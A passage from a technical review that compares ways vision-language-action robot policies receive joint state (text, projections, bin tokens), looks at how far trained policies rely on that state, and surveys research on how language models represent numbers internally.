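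π0 used a projection and the new recipe used text, so the encoding could have explained why the new model did better. The test was meant to rule this out. π0 did worse than the new model with either encoding, so on this task the training method mattered more than the encoding.

A clear strength of the design is that text and projected state both enter the VLM, so the entry point stays the same when the encoding changes. However, ten attempts may be too few to detect a moderate advantage for either encoding. For example, if a policy's score varied between attempts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure), two policies would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be significant under the t-test that Driess and colleagues use.

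Random starting weights alone can't explain the poor result for dedicated tokens, because the projection starts out random too. But even a random projection gives similar angles similar embeddings, whereas random bin tokens start without any order. The projection's success also means a policy can do this task well without using pretrained knowledge of numbers to interpret its state.

### Forty-five kitchen tasks

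Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen. They used 45 short tasks in three groups of 15, trained a separate policy for each group, and gave each task 50 attempts. These are the success rates for their three simplest ways of adding the current state:

| Tasks | No state | Text prompt | Projection into VLM | Projection into action expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
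| Picking up and placing objects | 61.7% | 68.7% | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Articulated objects, such as doors | 62.7% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 65.9% |
| Knobs, switches and appliances | 39.5% | 40.3% | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| All 45 | 54.6% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 55.7% |

Text has the highest average, 3.1 points above no state (95% interval 0.2 to 6.1), and is the only one of the five state designs whose interval excludes zero. This is evidence that text is better than no state, but not that it is better than a projection, since it leads the VLM projection by only 0.9 points. The two larger designs, a separate transformer stack for state and a module that rescales the action expert's activations, both reached 57.6%.

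Even the one positive interval is weaker evidence than it looks. Five designs were compared with the baseline. If none had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero about 23% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they share a baseline. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, and most of the results come from a single run.

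Text beats the VLM projection by 5.5 points at picking and placing but loses by 4.5 points on articulated objects. Zhao and colleagues think the two groups of tasks make different demands on control. They may be right, but chance could also explain part of the reversal. With 750 attempts per group, random variation between attempts alone gives the difference between two policies a standard error of roughly 2.5 points.

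Text also lost its lead on longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained each design on 20 tasks that chain two or three steps, such as placing two items and then closing a cabinet. The baseline policy, which had no state input, succeeded 28.4% of the time, and the VLM projection succeeded 34.4% of the time. Every other design with a single state, including text, stayed within a few points of the baseline.

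The most serious confound is that all these models started from the same π0.5 checkpoint, which Physical Intelligence had pretrained with text state. The text version kept an input it was already trained on, while each projection started out random and was trained only during fine-tuning. The no-state baseline is also affected, because it lost an input it had learned to use. Part of text's 3.1-point gain could therefore reflect the disruption caused by removing text after pretraining.

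The text and projection versions also differ in token count, precision and the number of new parameters. The state in the main experiments describes the hand, gripper and base rather than the arm's joint angles. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the longer tasks with joint angles, the VLM projection reached 33.6% and the action-expert projection 31.4%. Their study did not include tests on a real robot.

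### When a projection makes control worse

Wang and colleagues found a clear disadvantage for one kind of projection. They used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot gets five instructions in a row. The score is the average number of instructions it completes before its first failure. They kept the backbone, the data and the training budget the same and changed only how the state came in:

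| Encoding | Where it enters | Instructions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No state | – | 4.44 |
| Projection | Action head | 4.44 |
| Projection | VLM | 4.15 |
| Reused vocabulary tokens | VLM | 4.48 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that vocabulary tokens work better than learned projectors. The loss of 0.29 from projecting state into the VLM is large, but the gain of 0.04 from tokens is probably noise. In a second series of tests in the paper, adding the tokens alone gave 4.45 ± 0.02, against 4.44 ± 0.03 without state. That series reached 4.48 only after two further changes, and they don't explain why adding the tokens gives 4.45 in this series but 4.48 in the first.

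In one of those changes, the state tokens help choose which image patches the VLM receives. State matters more in this role. The full model, which uses both state and the instruction to choose patches, completed 4.52 instructions, compared with 3.40 for a version that used only the instruction. But the full model completed only 0.08 more than the original no-state policy, which processes every patch. The bigger benefit is speed, as the full model keeps about 12 of 100 image tokens and takes 22 milliseconds per step instead of 52.

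*VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for projections into the VLM. On LIBERO-plus, a benchmark that changes things like the lighting, camera position or instruction wording in simulated tasks, a linear projection into the VLM raised success from 80.5% to 87.7%. It made almost no difference on the unchanged tasks (97.6% against 98.0%), where there was hardly any room for improvement.

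Most of the gain came from episodes with a moved camera, where success rose from 64.9% to 87.2%. This makes sense because the policy can still get the arm's position from the joint readings when the camera view changes. With reworded instructions, success fell from 91.8% to 86.2%. Wu and colleagues give no error margins, and they didn't test joint states written as text. They also report a lower total, 83.4%, for input into the policy module, but that module received past actions instead of state, so the result is weak evidence about the best place for joint readings.

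The amount of training might explain why the same kind of input hurt in one study and helped in the other. Wang and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps with 8 examples each, or 400,000 examples. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with 256 examples each, or 2.56 million examples, at five times the learning rate. A random projection may need that much training before the VLM can use it, whereas reused vocabulary tokens start with embeddings from the VLM's own table. The two studies also used different VLMs and benchmarks, so this is a guess.

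### Why the studies disagree

If the guess is right, text's advantage should be largest when robot training is short or starts from a checkpoint that already uses text, and should shrink as training continues. This fits the results of Driess and colleagues, who trained on large robot datasets and found that both encodings worked. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train two copies of a VLM with no prior robot training, one with each encoding, and compare them at several points during training.

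The benchmarks also differ in how much state could help. A policy without state already completes 4.44 of 5 instructions on CALVIN and succeeds at 97.6% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks used by Wu and colleagues, so even a perfect encoding couldn't add much. RoboCasa365 leaves far more room for improvement, but a better encoding would help only with failures that better knowledge of the arm's position would prevent. A policy that misjudges where a knob is may fail with any encoding.

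Encoding and entry point often change together as well. Text enters through the VLM, whereas many projections go to the action expert, so a comparison of π0.5 with π0 mixes both choices with all the other differences between the models. The best comparisons keep one of the two fixed. For the VLM side, they give three different answers:

| Study | Discrete state in the VLM | Projected state in the VLM |
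|---|---|---|
| Driess and colleagues | Text works well, random tokens do worse | Works well |
| Wang and colleagues | Reused tokens about equal to no state | Clearly worse than no state |
| Zhao and colleagues | Text slightly ahead on short tasks | Ahead on longer tasks |

The results for dedicated tokens don't really conflict, because one group used random embeddings and the other reused old ones. Neither tested the other's version. Testing reused embeddings on the table-clearing task would show whether they close the gap.

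Some engineers now combine the encodings. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe a policy derived from π0.5 that gives every state value its own token:

token = E(bin) + e + Wφ(x)

E(bin) is the embedding of the value's bin, e is a learned vector for that joint, and φ(x) is a set of sines and cosines of the exact value x. An additional token contains a linear projection of the whole state. Larchenko and colleagues added the joint vector because, without it, a given bin would have the same embedding for the left shoulder and the right wrist. They initialized e and W to zero so that the new terms had no effect at first and the existing policy kept working.

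(Like mstar's documentation, they describe π0.5 itself as using one token per bin. That fits their own model, which keeps just 256 rows of the language model's embedding table, but not openpi's released code.)

Larchenko and colleagues' policy improved its score on 50 household tasks from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year. But they also trained it for much longer, made many other changes, and didn't test the state tokens separately, so the design shows little more than what experienced engineers consider worth trying.

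The same is true of the most capable model with projected state. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model can operate an espresso machine without task-specific training and fold laundry on a robot for which there was no laundry data. As in the recipe of Driess and colleagues, the error signal from the action expert doesn't reach the VLM. A model with projected state can clearly control a robot very well, but text might have worked just as well.

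### How many bins, and over what range?

Discrete encodings need a number of bins and a range, and bad choices can cost more than the choice between text and a projection. Wang and colleagues varied both on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks about the arrangement of objects. The bin widths below follow from their formula and are in normalised units:

| Bins | Range | Bin width | Success rate |
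|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −3 to 3 | 0.194 | 94.5% ± 0.1 |
| 256 | −3 to 3 | 0.024 | 98.4% ± 0.2 |
| 512 | −3 to 3 | 0.012 | 98.4% ± 0.3 |
| 256 | −1 to 1 | 0.008 | 96.1% ± 0.9 |
| 256 | −5 to 5 | 0.039 | 96.2% ± 0.6 |

For a joint with a standard deviation of 30°, 32 bins give steps of 5.8° and 256 bins give 0.7°. The finer steps helped, but halving them made no further difference.

The narrow range did worse despite having the finest bins, presumably because it clips too many readings. If the readings follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, and these all fall in the two outermost bins. The wide range's loss of 2.2 points is harder to explain. It seems large for bins 1.7 times as wide as the default ones, since going from 512 bins to 256 doubles their width and did not lower the score. Wang and colleagues suggest that a range this wide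 reduces the useful variation in the tokens. Differences between training runs may also have contributed.

These figures come from the full model, which also uses the state tokens to help choose image patches. A version that chose patches from the instruction alone reached 96.6%, higher than the full model with 32 bins. Coarse bins might hurt performance less in a model that takes state only as an ordinary input.

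π0.5 also uses a range of −1 to 1, but it sets those limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so about 2% of the training readings fall outside them instead of a third. The table is therefore not evidence against π0.5's range. The best number of bins may also be different for text, because the model can reuse what it learns about a digit across many bins. Neither Driess and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report results for text with other bin counts.

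A policy can perform well even when many of its state values are clipped. Larchenko and colleagues' 2025 model won that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks, but they later discovered that many of its state values had fallen outside the bins. The cameras may have made up for the lost readings. The team corrected the scaling for 2026, but there is no separate measurement of how much this helped.

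### What text costs in computation

According to Zhao and colleagues, writing the joint state as text adds about 1,114 billion arithmetic operations per training example, compared with 16.9 billion for projecting it into the VLM. When the trained model runs, text adds 282 billion operations per chunk of actions, compared with 4.3 billion for the projection. Text adds about 66 times as many operations in both cases because it takes about 66 tokens, while the projection takes one.

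Writing the state as text adds 66 tokens to the 784 image and instruction tokens the VLM already processes, which makes the input only about 8% longer. The figures are calculations rather than timings. Zhao and colleagues trained the text version at nearly the same speed as the version without state, because their software pads every prompt to a fixed length.

A projection into the action expert takes even fewer operations during training, 3.5 billion, because the expert is much smaller than the VLM. But it takes more than the VLM projection when the robot is running (7.6 billion against 4.3 billion), because the expert repeats the work at each of its ten steps. For a single current state, none of these differences is a strong reason to choose one encoding over another.

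### Past states

The number of tokens that text takes up matters more when the model also receives past states. Zhao and colleagues gave their text version only the current state, but tested the projections with histories of up to 96 states. Short histories improved control, while long ones eventually made it worse, especially for knobs and switches when the states went into the VLM. They chose eight states as a compromise.

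On the 20 longer tasks, the best place for the state depended on how many states there were:

| Projection into | State | 1 state | 8 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action expert | Hand and base pose | 28.2% | 39.0% |
| VLM | Hand and base pose | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| Action expert | Joint angles | 31.4% | 36.2% |
| VLM | Joint angles | 33.6% | 35.8% |

Giving the robot's state to the VLM worked better with one state, while giving it to the action expert worked better with eight, though for joint angles this last difference was only 0.4 points, well within the noise. The short tasks show the same tendency. Using eight states raised the action-expert version from 55.7% to 59.6%, the highest score for any design, but raised the VLM version by only 0.6 points.

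More states also mean more tokens, and the extra computation alone could help. To test this, Zhao and colleagues filled all eight places with copies of the current state. This version reached 30.8%, compared with 39.0% for a real history, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. So most of the gain comes from information about how the robot has been moving. The copies also give a rough measure of noise, because they add no information to the single state, yet the two versions differ by 2.6 points. That is more than the gap between text and the VLM projection on the 45 short tasks.

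Preparing toast, one of the longer tasks, suggests how a history of states helps. The robot has to place two items and then go back and close a cabinet. In 50 matched attempts, the versions with one and eight states placed both items about equally often (64% and 68%), but the version with one state went on to close the cabinet in 30% of attempts, compared with 56% for the version with eight. A short history can show which step the robot has just finished, while a single reading may look much the same before and after that step.

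Physical Intelligence puts its state histories in the VLM, where Zhao and colleagues found little benefit. Their result doesn't show that this is the wrong choice for π0.7 or the model in *MEM*, which also receive past camera images and train on far more varied data. The *MEM* model first trained with six observations one second apart, a history of five seconds, and further training extended this to as much as 54 seconds. A known danger of such histories is that a policy learns to continue its own past movements and ignore the scene. *MEM* reports good results without special measures against this, and suggests that the size and diversity of the training data may be the reason.

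## How much do trained policies rely on the state they receive?

If a policy doesn't use its state tokens, even a perfect interpretation of them explains nothing about how the arm moves. A policy that relies too much on state can repeat memorised movements while barely using the cameras, and it will look competent as long as the objects stay where they were in training.

Researchers have found some policies that rely almost entirely on the state and others that nearly ignore it, but their tests don't all measure the same thing. Some hide the state from a trained policy to see how much that policy depends on it, while others train a new policy without state to see whether the task requires it. A policy may fail when its state is hidden even though one trained without state could do the same task from camera images alone.

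### Why the current pose is a tempting shortcut

People who demonstrate a task tend to move the robot smoothly and along similar paths. Suppose the UR5e always picks up its napkin from roughly the same spot. The joint angles and the gripper opening then show how far along the movement is. A policy can reach a low training error by learning which action follows each pose, without finding the napkin in the image. If somebody moves the napkin, that policy fails, because joint readings contain no information about where objects are.

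Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, explain why training favours this shortcut. They consider a policy that processes images and state in separate branches and then combines the results. With a squared error, the training signal for the image branch is

∂L/∂ω = 2(â − a) · ∂â/∂f · ∂f/∂ω

where a is the demonstrated action, â the predicted one, f the visual features and ω the weights of the image branch. The factor (â − a) is the error that remains. When a gripper closes, its opening value drops from 1 to 0, while the image changes by a few pixels. The state branch therefore reduces the error quickly and leaves the image branch with less to learn from. The argument predicts slow or incomplete visual learning rather than none, since any error that state can't explain stays in the signal.

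To see when this matters, Lu and colleagues ran a policy without state on a simulated assembly task and let a policy with state take over for ten time steps. The swap did little harm while the arm was moving steadily. It did much more harm when the arm had to change what it was doing, for example to locate the base on which it would place a part. At those moments the policy needs the object's location, which only the cameras can provide.

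Across eight simulated tasks, adding state lowered the average success rate from 72.6% to 62.8%. These policies were small networks, each trained on 100 or 500 demonstrations of one task, so the result may not carry over to a large pretrained VLA. But Lu and colleagues found a similar drop, from 83% to 73% over four tasks, when they fine-tuned Octo, an open-source robot model. The effect of state also depends on how the policy combines its inputs. On the assembly task, adding the two sets of features together instead of joining them end to end gave 95%, compared with 82% without state, though the same change made another task worse.

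Lu and colleagues' remedy, GAP, slows learning in the state branch, especially around changes of movement. With GAP, the policies with state averaged 80.7% on the eight tasks, better than the policies without state. So state contained useful information, and the harm came from its effect on visual learning. In a separate test that supports this explanation, they froze the image branch of a policy trained with state and trained a new output network on top of it. This version completed the assembly task 61% of the time, compared with 74% when the image branch came from a policy trained with GAP.

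It is less clear that the benefit comes from the timing of the slowdown, because under the published formula GAP cuts the state branch's updates to at most 30% of their normal size even during steady movements. The paper also describes a small value of the strength setting as too little damping, but in the formula a smaller value means more damping.

### Policies that do better without state

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed state altogether. (They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who compared five state designs in a simulated kitchen.) They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder, using demonstrations at a single table height of 80 cm, and then changed the height. Each figure is the number of successes in 30 attempts:

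| Policy | 72 cm | 80 cm (as in training) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With state | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| With state, height reading shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With state, random noise added to the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Without state | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without state, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The row with the shifted reading is the most useful for interpretability. Correcting one number, the height reading, turned complete failure into complete success, so where the policy reached depended on that reading. This was true even though the cameras showed the new table height throughout. π0 receives state through a projection, so a policy can become this dependent on state without number tokens.

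Removing state worked this well only under two conditions. One was that the policy output actions as displacements of the hand from its current position. With joint-angle actions or absolute hand positions, policies without state still succeeded at the original height but failed every test at new heights or with the pen holder moved. This is because when the table and the hand both move up by 10 cm, the wrist camera's view and the hand movement needed to grasp the pen stay the same, but the joint movements that produce it change. A policy without state has no good way to infer those joint movements.

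The cameras also had to show everything relevant to the task. With only an overhead camera, the policy without state succeeded in 22% of attempts at new heights and 13% with the holder moved. Adding two wide-angle cameras on the wrist raised these rates to 98% and 58%. Removing the overhead camera then raised both to 100%, probably because its picture changes when objects move, while the wrist cameras move with the hand, so their views stay familiar.

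Across the real-world tasks where each test was possible, removing state raised average success from 0% to 85% at new table heights and from 6% to 64% after horizontal shifts. These results are close to the worst case for policies that use state, because Zhao, Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the table height fixed and the objects within a small area during training. When they trained a policy with state on table heights from 75 to 84 cm, it still succeeded only 12% of the time. This is weak evidence that more varied data wouldn't help, because the test heights of 72 and 90 cm were outside the training range.

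In familiar conditions, state made almost no difference. Policies with and without it were within about three percentage points of each other on all five real-world tasks, and on the simulated LIBERO tasks they averaged 93.8% with state and 94.5% without. You therefore can't tell from a standard benchmark score whether a policy relies on its state. Zhao, Lu and colleagues also report that their policies without state may need further training when the background changes.

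### When the state and the cameras disagree

A more direct test is to make the state conflict with the camera images. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with π0 on a real arm moving a cup. The researchers closed the gripper too early, so the state looked like a successful grasp while the cup was still standing on the table. In 46 of 50 attempts, the arm continued towards the goal with an empty gripper. With the state input set to zero, it did so in 17 of 50 attempts and went back for the cup in the other 33.

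Li and colleagues call the underlying problem false completion, defined as a policy behaving as if it had finished when the images show that it hasn't. The cup test measures something slightly different, whether the arm moves on to the next step after a failed grasp, but it is still good evidence that π0 relied more on its gripper reading than on the camera images. The 17 remaining errors must have another cause, perhaps that a closed gripper near a cup also looks much like a successful grasp in the images.

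Replacing the state with zeros also reduced success in normal conditions, from 70% to 40%. This doesn't fully support Li and colleagues' conclusion that state provides information that vision can't replace, because a policy trained with state may treat the zeros as a real pose and respond as if its arm were somewhere else. Results on LIBERO fit this explanation. Setting π0's state to zero lowered success by 3.7 percentage points in Li and colleagues' test, while Zhao, Lu and colleagues saw no drop when they trained π0 without state.

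*The state shortcut* (2026), a chapter of one developer's research log, reports that replacing the state with its average value raised a policy's error on the next action from 3.94 to 24.08. The same replacement barely changed the error of a policy trained with its state hidden 80% of the time (8.56 against 8.11). But even with the state visible, the second policy's error was more than twice the first's, so it had stopped relying on the state without learning to get the same information from the cameras. These figures are prediction errors on recorded data, not measures of success on a robot.

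A policy can memorise movements without receiving state. Li and colleagues built eight simulated tasks in which objects drop, swap places or start somewhere new. π0, which receives state, succeeded in 36% of attempts. OpenVLA, which doesn't, succeeded in 10%, and never when two similar objects had swapped places. A policy's failure to adjust to a moved object is therefore not enough to blame its joint readings. The comparison doesn't show that state helps, because OpenVLA is also weaker on ordinary tasks.

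### A policy that uses state only a little

The kitchen policies of Zhao and colleagues, which started from π0.5, seem to be near the other extreme. Adding the current state raised their success by at most 3.1 points on short tasks. Zhao and colleagues also measured how state changed the predicted actions on 180 recorded inputs. For each input, they compared the change that state caused with the change needed to reach the demonstrated action:

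| Projected state | Size relative to the change needed | Agreement in direction (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| One state, into the VLM | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| One state, into the action expert | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Eight states, into the action expert | 0.38 | 0.27 |

A cosine of 1 would mean that state moved the action straight towards the demonstrated one, and 0 that the two directions were unrelated. Multiplying the two columns roughly estimates the useful effect. By this estimate, a single state in the VLM closed about 7% of the gap to the demonstrated action, a single state in the action expert about 1%, and eight states about 10%. Most of the change state made to the action was therefore unrelated to the correction the action needed. As in the attention measurements, the zeroed embedding may account for part of the effect.

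The difference from the pen-holder policy probably comes from the training data. The robot's pose predicts the next action almost perfectly when the table height and holder are fixed, but much less well in a simulated kitchen where scenes, objects and starting positions vary. If this is right, interpreters can't assume that two π0.5 checkpoints rely on state equally, even if they share an architecture and encoding.

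### Do the models that interpreters study receive state?

Some published results involve no state tokens. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines how π0.5 and OpenVLA use images and language, mainly on LIBERO. It describes π0.5's input as camera images, a start token, the instruction and a newline. This matches the format that openpi's tokenizer produces without state (*pi0 / src /openpi /models /tokenizer.py*).

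The LIBERO version of π0.5 in that study therefore almost certainly had openpi's setting for text state, `discrete_state_input`, switched off. The default is "on", according to *pi0.5 LoRA*, a model card for another fine-tuned π0.5. The card also describes sibling models with the setting off as using "continuous state", which is doubtful. π0 does use continuous state, but π0.5 replaced π0's projection with text, so switching off the text most likely leaves the model with no state at all. Even if a projection remained, the prompt would contain no joint readings.

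Shi and colleagues blocked the action tokens from attending to different parts of the input. Without access to the images, π0.5's success rate fell to between 0% and 4%. Without access to the text, it stayed above 96% on three of the four LIBERO task sets and fell to 39% on the fourth, which has longer tasks. They conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a route from vision to action. But they compared images with instructions, so the results don't show that π0.5 relies more on vision than on joint readings. In a version with text state, blocking the text would also hide the joint values, and the result could be quite different. The study's measurements of how robot training changes π0.5's text representations don't involve joint values either, nor does any result on the original OpenVLA's inputs.

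Other π0.5 results are harder to classify because more than one LIBERO checkpoint exists. The model card for LeRobot's *pi05 libero finetuned fixed* lists state among the inputs, so "π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO" doesn't establish whether a model receives state. This affects how to interpret *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), which recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the model was doing another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task, and the paper concludes that the arm's movements are tied to absolute positions in the workspace. Joint readings could supply those positions if the checkpoint received state. Otherwise, the positions would have to come from the images, where an object's place in the picture is a good guide to its place in the room because the camera is fixed.

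Before starting a study, a researcher can check whether and how a policy receives state. Decoding the token IDs of one prompt shows whether it contains joint values, and the list of weights shows whether the checkpoint has a state projection. If the policy receives state, changing one joint value while keeping the images and random noise fixed shows whether the actions respond. Another plausible reading from the dataset is a better replacement value than a zero or a blank.

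## What do language models already know about numbers?

Language training teaches a model to represent both the digits of a number and its rough size. When π0.5 receives the bin index 175, it has therefore already learned to represent those tokens as a number. Most studies of these representations use models that tokenize 175 as a single token, whereas π0.5 splits it into 1, 7 and 5, so only some of their results apply to π0.5.

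### Digits on circles

Language models make odd mistakes in arithmetic. A model that gets the sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834, which is only one away from the correct answer, 833. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) suspected that models store numbers digit by digit. They tested this on Llama 3 8B, which has one token for every number up to 999, and on Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit.

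For each digit, they trained a probe to find a plane in the activations where the ten possible values lie on a circle:

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)]

Each step from one digit to the next is a turn of 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 9 is next to 0. The probe is a matrix P with two rows, fitted so that Ph is as close as possible to circle(t), where h is the activation vector. A number like 175 has three circles, one each for the hundreds, tens and units.

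The probes for base-10 digits got every digit right for 91% of held-out numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Accuracy was below 20% for most other bases, and below 1% for a probe that mapped the whole number to a point on a single circle.

Levy and Geva also edited the circles in Llama. Flipping the activation to the opposite side of the tens circle should add 5 to that digit, wrapping around at 10, so 375 becomes 325. The model wrote the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close number in about half. Editing along a straight line for the number's value produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. So Llama uses the digit circles, but because these edits often missed the intended number, the results suggest that it also stores the number in some other form or had already passed it on before the edit.

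### A line and four waves

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the whole number at once. They fitted the activation for a number a with a straight line plus waves of four periods:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a fitted matrix that places these nine values in the model's activation space. The first value grows with the number. The wave of period 2 separates odd from even, the wave of period 10 gives the last digit, and the wave of period 100 gives the position within each hundred. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, hence the name "generalised helix" for the whole shape.

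The researchers tested the nine-value helix by activation patching in GPT-J, an older open model, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. While the model processed one sum, they replaced its activation at the first number with the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer matching the new number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's full activation for that number and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The helix's nine values therefore carry most of what the model needs for addition.

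The helix worked less well on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the full activation and 6.65 for the nine components that explain the most variance. Part of the number code therefore seems to lie outside the helix, and a robot policy might depend on that part, since it has no obvious need to add joint readings.

### The same waves in different models

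Wave-like patterns for numbers appear in the input embeddings of several model families. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of probe on Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, all of which have one token for each number up to 999. A probe built from sines and cosines recovered held-out numbers almost perfectly and beat linear, logarithmic and binary probes. Its accuracy fell to zero on shuffled embeddings, so the pattern was not an artifact of the probe.

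OLMo 2 32B was the exception: its embeddings show little of the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can evidently handle numbers well without that pattern.

In the follow-up *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all the models they compared. They also used probes to read numbers from the internal activations of six models processing ordinary text about times, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. The probes were right more than 90% of the time in most cases, and a probe trained on one layer usually worked on other layers, except the first and last.

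Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on bare sums, but probes trained on sums did poorly on sentences. A row of joint readings is neither a sentence nor a sum, so either type of probe might fail on a robot prompt.

### Size on a compressed scale

Numbers in a model's activations are also arranged by size, with large numbers squeezed together. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and fitted them with

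d = α + β |log n₁ − log n₂|

On a logarithmic scale, 100 is as far from 200 as 1 is from 2. At Llama's best layers, this scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance between the model's representations of numbers, while ordinary differences explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic scale also fitted Mistral and Qwen better. Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones, and Cacioli suggests that this alone may be enough to make the models place large numbers closer together.

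Cacioli then compared size with the number of digits. Logarithmic size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in distance, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%. But this comparison doesn't test which digits a number contains. It leaves out the difference between 175 and 185, which Levy and Geva's circles distinguish, because both have three digits.

His choice of numbers also makes an effect of size easier to detect than an effect of the last digit, because 15 is the only test number from 10 upwards that doesn't end in zero. He planned to check for a wave code only if the simpler formulas fitted badly. They didn't, so he never ran the check, and the study is weak evidence against a wave code.

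### Where 175 sits

The number 175 has different neighbours under the three accounts. The table compares 175 with 174, 185 and 75, using circles of radius 1 and natural logarithms. The first row gives the corresponding movement of the UR5e's base joint from the earlier example.

| Distance from 175 | 174 | 185 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the joint | 0.7° | 7° | 70° |
| Three digit circles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
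| Helix, four circles together | 2.40 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Helix, straight line | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithmic line | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.847 |

Under the digit code, all three numbers are equally far from 175, because each differs from it by one step in one digit (counting 75 as 075). The helix's circles put 174 furthest from 175, although the two are neighbours, mainly because one is even and the other is odd. The circles give 75 and 175 the same position, so only the helix's straight line separates them.

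Both lines keep the numbers in the same order as the joint's positions, but the logarithmic line distorts the distances between them. On that line, a 7° turn from bin 5 to bin 15 spans about 20 times the distance of a 7° turn from bin 175 to bin 185.

Real models won't match the table exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found larger circles for longer periods and fitted the helix only to numbers up to 99. When they included larger numbers, GPT-J's main direction of variation showed a sharp break at 100, so one helix may not cover both 75 and 175.

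### Do digits or magnitude dominate?

The results for Llama and Mistral are compatible, and they differ partly because of the methods used. Overall distances between activations mostly reflect whatever varies most, while a probe can pick out a small component and ignore the rest. If a number's size moved an activation by 10 units and its last digit moved it by 1 (invented figures), a study of distances would find mainly size, but a probe could still read the digit perfectly.

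The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger when they differed in a single digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. A model that compared the numbers by size should have made the fewest errors on the hundreds, where the gap between the numbers is largest.

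But when Cacioli asked an instruction-tuned version of the same model to compare amounts in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", size did matter. Accuracy rose from 75% when the amounts differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Llama probably has both codes, and the task probably determines which one matters more. Mistral didn't show the same effect of relative size, even though its activations have the same compressed scale.

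The size pattern may also be clearest in layers where it has little effect on the output. Cacioli shifted Llama's activations along the size direction and, for comparison, in random directions. At layer 5, where the size pattern was still modest, the shift along the size direction affected the model's choice 4.1 times as much as a random shift. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. Later layers might still use size in a way that a shift along one line doesn't affect, but a researcher who picks a layer for its clear size pattern may be studying one that has little influence on the output.

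### A visible wave is not proof of a usable code

Researchers often look for waves in number embeddings with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings vary at each period. A spike at period 10 suggests that the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit have something in common. Fu, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) that a linear probe for the last digit can't work without variation at that period or its harmonics, but that the probe may do barely better than chance however strong that variation is.

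Their proof gives every number a one-dimensional embedding:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 175 is at 25.51 and 185 is at 25.54. All the numbers up to 999 that end in 5 lie between 25 and 28, and no other numbers do, so a linear probe can separate them. With B = 31, 175 moves to 552 and 185 to 583, and numbers with other endings fall between them. The Fourier strength at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

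A trained network can also have a strong wave at period 10 when a probe can't read a number's last digit from it. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM had the stronger wave, but a probe for the last digit did no better than chance on it. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

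In eight large pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, linear probes can decode a number's last digit almost perfectly from the model's internal representations. Probing alone doesn't establish that the models use that digit.

### One token per digit

A model with whole-number tokens can store the helix in its embedding table, because a number such as 175 has its own row. A digit-based model has to assemble the number in later layers, and Levy and Geva's result shows that Mistral can do this. A probe at the last digit's position could recover all the digits of the number, but only after some processing in the early layers.

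Digit tokens also make part of the task easier. They largely supply the information that 47 is 4 tens and 7 units, which a model with whole-number tokens has to learn. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), switching to digit tokens let a model reach the 90% mark on problems with two-digit numbers 6.6 times sooner.

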